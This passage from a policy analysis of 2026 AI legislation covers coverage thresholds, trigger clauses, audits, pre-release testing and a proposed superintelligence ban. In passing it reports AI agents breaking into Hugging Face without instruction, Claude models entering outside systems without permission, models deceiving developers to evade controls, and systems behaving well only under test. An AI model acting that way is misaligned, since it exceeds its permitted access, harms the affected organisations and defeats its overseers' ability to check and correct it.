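Revenue appears in audited accounts, so it is hard to dispute. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar exemption. Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups still deny that these exemptions spare them the burden of compliance. A revenue test also misses companies that spend heavily and sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. The FRONTIER Act would count spending too,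 but a "large" developer must have had both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years, so the act could still miss a company like Sutskever's.

A law can set its scope by a company's revenue or spending, or by a model's compute or cost. A law that covers companies can easily include every model they use internally, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. The EU chose to regulate models, and Winter and Bullock point out that it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own obligations. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that it does if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

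Defining coverage by measured capability comes closest to what worries legislators. If a law covers any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it applies however the developer built the model. But someone has to test each model once it exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

An agency can also keep a list of covered companies or models and add to it as it learns about them. The EU combines a list with a compute threshold. A developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ operations has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold based on their test results, number of users and other features. This is better than a threshold or a list alone because developers know roughly where they stand and the Commission can still act on a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

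The laws and bills differ more in who may change the cutoff for coverage than in where they set it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary write a new definition only with Congress's approval, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The Sanders-Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would have the head of a new AI department adjust the cutoff every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

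| Law or bill | Main line | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10²⁵ operations, plus models the Commission names | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California SB 53, in force | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | A state agency for compute from 2027, the legislature for cost |
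| FRONTIER Act, a bill | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for two tiers of bigger companies | A Commerce Department official, who may only raise it |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ operations | The energy secretary, with Congress's approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill | 10²⁵ operations for the pause | The secretary of the new department, every year |

### Why thresholds go out of date

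California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock think legislators added this threshold to reassure start-ups. In January 2025, four months after the governor vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It later reported that the extra training that made the model reason cost $294,000. Together, these reported costs are about 6% of California's threshold.

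DeepSeek's figure leaves out staff, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, so developing R1 cost far more. But SB 1047 would also have measured the cost of the training run by the rental price of the computing, so the comparison is fair. Outside estimates put the training at roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold, so R1 would have fallen below that threshold too.

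Winter and Bullock overstate slightly in calling the cost threshold "more or less obsolete" after DeepSeek, because the largest American developers were still spending more than $100 million on a model and the bill would have covered them. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek's R1 could cause the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent. The threshold's main defect was that developers of similarly capable models would have had different legal duties if one had trained its model more cheaply. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related criticism in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

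Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needed for a given score had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a fall of about threefold a year. At that rate, if a dangerous capability first appeared in a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, a developer could reproduce it with 10²⁵ operations about 2.1 years later. Epoch's plausible range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which would make that time anywhere from 17 months to almost four years.

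The true rate in 2026 may be higher, because the estimate predates reasoning models. METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR was not measuring compute there, but the last column of the table shows what would happen if this kind of efficiency were also improving twice as fast, at ninefold a year.

| Years after the capability appears | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Compute needed if it falls ninefold a year |
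|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

A single threshold cannot both keep covering this capability and cover only frontier models. The first goal requires lowering the line every year, while the second requires raising it, because companies keep training on more compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by outside estimates, so the EU's line already catches models that are years behind the best.

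The FRONTIER Act does not seem to choose between these aims. An under secretary of commerce would set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of software and chips. Those advances usually call for lower thresholds, but the bill lets the under secretary only raise them. The timetable is also slow, since the under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after its final publication. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell threefold each year, it would drop almost sixteenfold in those two and a half years.

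### Superintelligence as a legal term

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of their bill, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The bill they introduced defined it as AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Claude Fable 5.2 already matches professionals on 41% of the projects in the freelance index, so a prosecutor could plausibly argue that it meets the early definition, though it clearly doesn't exceed humans in most domains, as the later one requires.

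The new wording still leaves open whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist, and who decides what counts as a domain. The bill also covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. That describes the danger well, but nobody can safely test whether an AI has that capability.

The sponsors tried to solve this by also banning any system with a "precursor" to superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system with any one of them would be banned. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' September press release stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the permanent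 ban would already cover leading models. Supporters may want this result, but members should know before they vote whether a ban on superintelligence would also ban current models such as Claude.

Criminal penalties make this vagueness more serious. The bill's prison sentences apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that ordinary people cannot understand. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to guess at the risk posed by an imaginary typical case. Judges would find it even harder to decide what "could lead to" superintelligence.

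A vague definition does much less harm in a law that only asks people to study the subject. A 2025 Senate bill would set up a defence committee on artificial general intelligence, which BillTrack50 describes as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. A proposed amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have Defense Department officials develop and maintain their own definitions of highly advanced AI. If these definitions prove wrong, officials can rewrite them, and no one will have been imprisoned because of the mistake.

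For a ban, legislators could describe the broad danger in a statement of purpose and make it a crime to break a specific, published limit. Congress regulated uranium by type and quantity, and Britain's Parliament set a 14-day limit on embryo research. Developers could design around a list of traits, however. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 covered rifles with two or more features from a short list, such as a bayonet mount or flash suppressor, and manufacturers removed features and sold nearly the same guns. An agency that could add limits after giving notice could respond to such changes faster than Congress did.

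### Changing the rules without a new law

Legislatures usually keep technical rules current by setting the aim and letting an agency fill in the numbers, which the agency can revise without waiting for the legislature. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, argues for an approach that keeps more of the decision with elected members. Legislators would pass laws now for several possible futures, and each law would take effect automatically if its future arrived.

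His main tool is the trigger clause, a provision that takes effect only when a stated event happens. He combines several into a decision tree, so that one set of policies might start if jobs disappear and another if they grow. He also uses sliding scales, which tighten a rule gradually as a measurement rises. For example, he suggests banning developers from training models on research about human behavioural weaknesses once the models reach a set benchmark, or banning more of this material as models improve. AI companies already make "if-then" promises of this kind, but he objects that these promises are voluntary and that each company decides what is enough.

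Skladany expects adaptive laws to make legislators think through outcomes before they happen and to let companies know the rules in advance. He also cites the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, who argues that such laws use an agency's expertise without deferring to it too much. But companies can be certain of the rules only if legislators leave the triggers alone, and Skladany answers the charge of inflexibility by saying that legislators can always change them. More importantly, he rarely names the benchmark that would trigger a rule. Choosing one is difficult because a score that looks remote can soon become common, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam between January 2025 and the end of that year.

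Simpler events make better triggers. In *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a version of the argument for the Financial Times, Skladany recommends using reliable government data and letting courts settle disputes. He mentions earlier trigger laws on abortion, rent control and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Several American states had passed abortion bans that would start if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. That ruling was easy to verify, but after it came in June 2022, a North Dakota judge found that the state's attorney general had started the 30-day countdown to its ban too early.

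Review dates are weaker than triggers because they only require someone to look at the law again. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes to the definitions every year, but legislators may ignore them. A sunset clause goes further by ending the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Frazier favours sunset clauses combined with a duty to gather data. His example is bills in Utah and Washington that would make AI companion apps remind people, as often as every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Nobody knows whether frequent reminders work or whether people learn to ignore them, so it makes sense for such a law to expire after the evidence arrives.

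A sunset clause also favors whoever benefits if Congress does nothing. The assault weapons ban expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, while Congress has extended the nuclear liability cap, which the industry wanted, past every expiry date since 1967. If an AI safety law were set to expire in 2031, the companies it regulates would probably be richer by then than they are now. It would be safer to let particular thresholds and reporting forms expire while keeping the agency and its right to test models.

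Regulatory sandboxes let a company test a product under supervision for a limited time while the regulator relaxes some rules. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining it, which suggests that the scheme helped companies but doesn't show that it improved the rules. The AI Act requires every EU country to set up a sandbox, though the deadline has slipped to August 2027, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Sandboxes suit uses that a company can stop, such as a tool that sorts job applications, but they are a poor way to learn about a model that might escape the trial's limits.

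### A capability trigger, drafted and tested

A trigger for AI that automates AI research would deal with the same danger as the first precursor in the Sanders-Casar bill. It might read as follows:

> The AI Institute shall keep a secret set of 200 AI research tasks, each of which takes an experienced researcher one to two working days without AI. Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations shall give the Institute access to each new model within 14 days of first using it for research. If a model completes at least half of the tasks without human help, the Institute shall announce this publicly within 60 days of gaining access. The duties in Part 3 shall apply to the model's developer 30 days after the announcement.

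OpenAI's agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks by October 2026, and the share was rising fast. Tasks of one to two days are harder, so companies are probably still below the threshold, but they could reach it soon.

Measuring the result would take a lot of work but is possible. If two researchers had to try each task to establish how long it takes, the Institute would need about 600 working days, or nearly three years of one person's time. The words "working without AI" matter because the tasks would otherwise become harder each year as the researchers' own tools improved. The score would also be uncertain. With 200 tasks, a model that could do 47% of such work would reach half by luck about one time in five, and a model that could do 53% would fall short just as often. Legislators should decide whether it is worse to cover the weaker model or miss the stronger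 one. If the duties are light, they could set the passing score at 43%, which a model that could do half the work would miss only about 2% of the time.

Developers would have a strong incentive to get a low score. They could give the Institute's testers a slower version of the model, a small budget or poor instructions. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to compare the test score with the company's records of how much research its agents complete, and to fine the company for misleading the testers. The clause should also define "model" to include the tools and other agents a company uses with it. Otherwise a company could submit one agent that scores low, even if a thousand of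 them working together would score high.

A developer should not decide whether its own model has crossed the line. Anthropic reported in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, while METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgements may have been honest, but Anthropic had more to lose from a finding that the threshold had been crossed. The draft gives the decision to the Institute and requires the finding to be published, so a minister cannot quietly withhold it.

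A government that opposed the law could still refuse to fund the tests, so the trigger would never operate. Congress could prevent this by having the duties start automatically if the Institute misses its 60-day deadline. The Sanders-Casar bill would halt development until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, so a president who opposed AI could prolong the halt by leaving posts empty. An automatic start is reasonable for reporting duties that cost little, but a halt should not depend on how quickly an agency hires.

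Companies will challenge some findings however the clause is worded. Ordinary courts could take a year or more to decide, by which time the model might be obsolete. A small tribunal of judges and technical experts could hear appeals within 30 days, with the duties applying in the meantime. It would decide only whether the Institute ran the test properly. The legislature would decide whether automated AI research is dangerous enough to need new duties when it passes the clause.

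Under the draft, a company whose model scores 49% has no extra duties, while one whose model scores 50% has all of them. Better testing would not fix this defect. A sliding scale, with checks that become closer at 25%, 50% and 75%, would reduce both the temptation to stop just short of a threshold and the damage from an inaccurate score.

### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act shows how a carefully planned law can stall. It sets strict duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Act left European standards bodies to write much of the technical detail on how a company could show that it complied. The standards were late, and so were some of the national authorities that had to enforce the rules, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

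In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start once the standards and other support tools were available, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The proposal also set latest possible start dates in case the standards never came. The European Parliament and the member states dropped that condition and kept the dates, which are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

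Under the trigger, the people who write the standards could have delayed the law by working slowly, and many of them are employed by companies it regulates. Fixed dates remove this problem, but the first deadline was also fixed and legislators moved it. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. That is probably good advice, though the first postponement gives them some reason to hope for a second.

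The delay will have effects long after 2027. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. A company therefore has a reason to launch its recruitment software in November 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, denied that the EU was "backing down". TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also reports that technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns, so late standards were probably not the only reason for the delay. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the change only gave Brussels more time. If she is right, companies will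 have the standards by 2027 and still find the duties excessive.

The rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, took effect on schedule in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. These rules apply to far fewer companies and rely on a code of practice that independent experts wrote in under ten months, instead of on formal standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists "common specifications", a substitute for standards that the Commission could write itself, among the documents companies still needed for the high-risk rules. A legislature that relies on an outside standards body should require its own agency to publish interim rules by a set date if the standards are late.

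### The democratic objection to delegation

Voters cannot remove an official who changes a threshold the way they can remove a legislator who writes a bad law. Winter and Bullock, who support delegation, accept that it is reasonable to worry about giving unaccountable agencies so much authority over such an important technology. Officials may also come to share the aims of the industry they regulate, as those at the Atomic Energy Commission did.

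The objection is strongest when a law gives an agency a moral choice and treats it as a technical one. The FRONTIER Act would have private auditors, licensed by the under secretary, judge whether the largest developers control catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level. The bill defines that level as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. In Jones's models, the largest acceptable risk of extinction ranged from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on how people value money, long lives and future generations. Auditors have no special expertise in choosing among those values. Congress could set the level of risk itself and leave the auditors to decide whether a model meets it.

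Delegation can also weaken a law. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the Commission limit how the Act applies in industries whose own laws already contain similar AI requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The aim is to avoid duplicate paperwork, but companies will now lobby the Commission for exemptions.

Under the EU's AI Act, either the European Parliament or the member states can block a change to the compute threshold within three months, and either can revoke the power to make such changes. Congress has less control over US agencies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber cannot overrule an executive decision by itself, so cancelling a rule takes a vote of both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Presidents seldom sign the repeal of rules that their own officials wrote.

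American courts also limit what agencies can decide. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political significance. Since 2024 judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A bill should therefore state explicitly that the agency may define "frontier model".

The law should also limit the agency's power to change the threshold. Congress could let the agency set it anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations after publishing its evidence, and require a vote of Congress for anything outside that range. In an emergency, the agency could go outside the range for six months, after which the old threshold would return unless Congress approved the new one. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that first needed 10²⁶ operations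 would take about four years to drop below the bottom of the range. Congress would have one or two elections in that time to reconsider the range.

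## Choosing duties, from disclosure to prohibition

After deciding which developers a law covers, legislators must decide what to require of them. They could ask for promises, make companies publish their safety policies, require outside audits or pre-release tests, or ban some systems altogether. Stricter duties can prevent more harm, but they do more damage if they are mistaken, and officials need to know more to enforce them. No federal law yet imposes any of these duties on American frontier developers. The bills described below will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

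### Promises and light statutes

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It has four layers of checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team should confirm that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the monitoring. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that managers fix any problems.

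The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so it should apply to an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. But the accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it leaves open who chooses the auditors and which standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint about ten people to watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so breaking a specific public promise can have legal consequences, but a promise of "robust" controls is probably too vague to enforce this way.

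The accord may matter more politically. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often want AI to develop more slowly. Sacks had dismissed the evaluators' work as "pseudoscience". Trump has now endorsed outside audits, and he signed a text allowing that it may make sense to write the four steps into law. Republicans who vote for mandatory audits can therefore say they are following the president.

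Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 works in a similar way. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, which are supposed to cooperate, but it contains no fines. This may be enough for Japanese companies that want good relations with their ministries, but a foreign developer has less to lose by ignoring the advice.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI, manage the risks of uses such as medical care and lending, and assess the safety of models trained with very large amounts of computing. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has said it will not collect fines for at least the first year. The law mainly gives officials a legal basis for asking questions, which is a reasonable first step for a country whose own companies are still catching up.

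### Safety policies and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. After a critical safety incident, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and then revised to resemble California's law, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Most of its duties start in January 2027.

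The European Union reaches a similar result through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice can use it to show that they comply. Signatories send a safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. Their deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

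These laws mostly let companies choose their own safety standards. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a public template based mainly on the EU code, has sections on identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, with blanks for the company to fill in. A developer that sets itself easy tests can therefore obey the law and still release a dangerous model. Disclosure works only when someone else reacts, such as a customer who switches supplier or a legislator who sees the need for a stricter rule.

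A reporting duty also depends on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so California law probably did not require a report. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A lawyer could argue that the agents did this, but would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 has the same gap. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte sponsors with the Democrat Lori Trahan, defines incidents more broadly. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is injured.

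Any legislature copying the Californian law should remove the injury requirement, because people can learn from harmless accidents before anyone gets hurt. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. The public should not have to rely on voluntary disclosure. A bill introduced in the House on 25 June 2026 would also make developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the commerce secretary, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

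Disclosure rules cost the leading companies little, since they already write most of these documents, but breaking the rules would also cost them little. OpenAI's revenue was approaching $70 billion a year in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit. The table shows how long the company would need to take in revenue equal to the largest fine under each law.

| Law or bill | Largest fine for breaking disclosure or safety duties | Time for OpenAI to earn it |
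|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | 9 seconds |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a year | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue | 11 days |

Bad publicity may worry a company more than any of the American fines. But a tiny fine for hiding facts gives a company more reason to hide those it expects to be damaging. If fines grow with revenue, as the EU's do, legislators don't have to guess how rich the companies will become.

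### Audits and licensed assessors

Obernolte and Trahan started with a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it ran to 269 pages, and House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, keeps the part about dangerous models. In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

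The bill would require two kinds of outside check. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. Very large developers, those that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, would also hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a government licence. The assessor would judge whether the framework and the company's actual precautions reduce the risk enough. Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model after one afternoon of testing for biological dangers. If it does that testing, it passes the audit, but a competent assessor should still fail it.

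The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes assessors who could see unredacted records at any time. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then restrict the model. The framework must cover a company's decisions to use a model internally as well as its decisions to release one, so an assessor could have questioned OpenAI's arrangements for containing its agents before the break-in. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so much military use would fall outside it.

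The developer would choose and pay its assessor. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Obernolte and Trahan's bill tries to prevent this by barring developers and their annual auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and by requiring assessors to report their sources of funding and show that they are independent of the industry. An assessor can also lose its licence if a model it verified is found to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it.

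The licence rule gives assessors a good reason to report problems. It also rewards them for listing every conceivable weakness, because a warning on page 200 would protect the licence as well as one on page one. The rule also depends on how well the department applies it. An assessor might reasonably fear losing a $50 million client this year more than losing its licence after a disaster that may never come. Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially in high-stakes cases. It also proposes paying evaluators from a common industry fund. Congress should add both measures to the FRONTIER Act, since they would remove most of the incentive to be lenient.

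Supporters and critics of private assessors both start from the fact that nobody has a settled method for testing whether a frontier model is safe. Sacks's "pseudoscience" remark is a crude version of this point. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private assessors, instead of giving the whole job to the government, because the tests still have to be invented. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that specialists in the industry have more capacity and would compete. But assessors who compete for developers' business have reason to be lenient, so competition would improve the tests only if someone other than the developer chose the assessor.

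The government's side of the arrangement looks weak, which is the focus of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who runs the system, so senators would not vote on the choice. That official would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, licensing and when a modified model needs a new report. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and complete a first audit. If Congress passed the bill in April 2027, the first audits might not arrive until April 2028.

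Industry critics objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The cost of auditing is small for the companies that need an assessor. Each would have spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, and the $71 million recently committed to METR is roughly 2% of that. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem, because assessors would compete with developers and the government for the same small group.

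### Testing before release

Anthropic's framework, published alongside Amodei's June essay, goes further than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. They would have to test their models for the dangers Amodei listed and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the full report would then publish its own review and state whether the company had removed anything important from the public version.

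A government agency could act if a required report were missing, if the evaluator lacked independence or skill, or if the company gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place. The agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to limit this power, such as requiring the agency to ask a court for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

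Forbidding the agency to use its own judgement would protect companies from political favouritism, which Anthropic has good reason to fear after the government made it withdraw its newest models in June. But if an evaluator missed a danger that government scientists could see, the agency could do nothing. Going to court is the better safeguard, because a judge can ask for evidence of the danger, whoever found it. Anthropic's text already allows temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent, and these lapse unless a court upholds them.

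Amodei compares his proposal to aviation regulation, but the defaults are opposite. The FAA has to certify an aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell it, while under Anthropic's framework a developer could release a model without approval, and the agency would need a reason to intervene. That intervention is closest to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft after a fault appears. Intervening after release works for a hosted model but not for published weights. A legislature could adopt Anthropic's default for hosted models and require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a model above the threshold.

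Developers would also have to describe any internal model that is much riskier than those on the market, but the agency's main remedy would be to stop deployment. A company could therefore keep using a dangerous model in its own research.

Requiring approval before release delays access to better models. If the best score on the freelance index kept doubling about every three months and every model waited 60 days, customers would be using models that complete about two-thirds as many projects as the ones awaiting approval. For ordinary office work that is a noticeable loss, though it would not grow as long as reviews took 60 days. The FDA's experience suggests that reviews might get longer, so a law should set a deadline and make the agency explain any extension to the legislature.

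Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would require federal testing sooner. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI and fine companies that refused to take part at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Government testing is voluntary for now. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share models with officials before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

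The Senate bill with the most powerful sponsors is the vaguest. Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune introduced an AI safety bill in 2023 that would have let companies self-certify that they met federal standards. They are now revising it with Ted Cruz. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, unnamed sources told Politico that drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. Until the sponsors publish the text, it is unclear whether it would let an official stop a release. Anthropic's August risk report suggests that self-certification would be a weak substitute for that power.

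### Prohibition

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The ban covers building, possessing or funding a prohibited system, according to Reason. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development and, after the pause, require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The sponsors compare these punishments to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

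The argument for a ban is that testing may fail for the most dangerous systems. A company can learn from a failed test of a cyberattack tool, but developers might not get another try if a system is able to overpower them. A very capable system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Some people who build AI find this convincing. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has proposed a similar ban.

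Opponents say that a ban would leave the country defenceless. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that American companies would lose the models they need to defend computer networks while Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek carried on. The sponsors reply that the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Those measures would take years, though, and the American ban would start at once. The cyberdefence objection is strongest against the bill's precursor list, which includes the ability to hack into computers. Companies use the same ability to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

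Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers seriously but warns that a cabinet department would decide for political reasons which AI systems may proceed. The June intervention against Anthropic makes this a reasonable concern, even without a new department. *Bern notice* also cites the losses of the Postal Service and the passenger railway Amtrak, but these are weak evidence of whether a government can inspect AI companies. The FAA or the nuclear regulator would be a fairer comparison.

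Townhall's *Bernie Sanders' War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) dismisses the danger as a marketing pitch, arguing that a product able to end civilization sounds able to transform a customer's business. Executives may well benefit from such talk, which is a reason to have outsiders check their claims, as audits would. But the article also describes current AI as elaborate "if-then" rules and puts autonomous systems decades away, although it appeared two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without instruction.

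A narrower ban may have a better chance of passing. Reason reports that Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract Republicans. The ban bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A workable bill would forbid conduct rather than a model's ability. For example, it could bar companies from training a new frontier model unless people had reviewed and approved its design and training code. Inspectors could check the records of who approved what, and companies could keep selling today's models. Approval could easily become a formality when AI agents write thousands of changes a day, so the law would have to require enough qualified reviewers.

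Jones's and Bostrom's models count against a permanent ban, but legislators who accept them could still support banning a particular practice until researchers know how to control it.

### Making developers pay for harm

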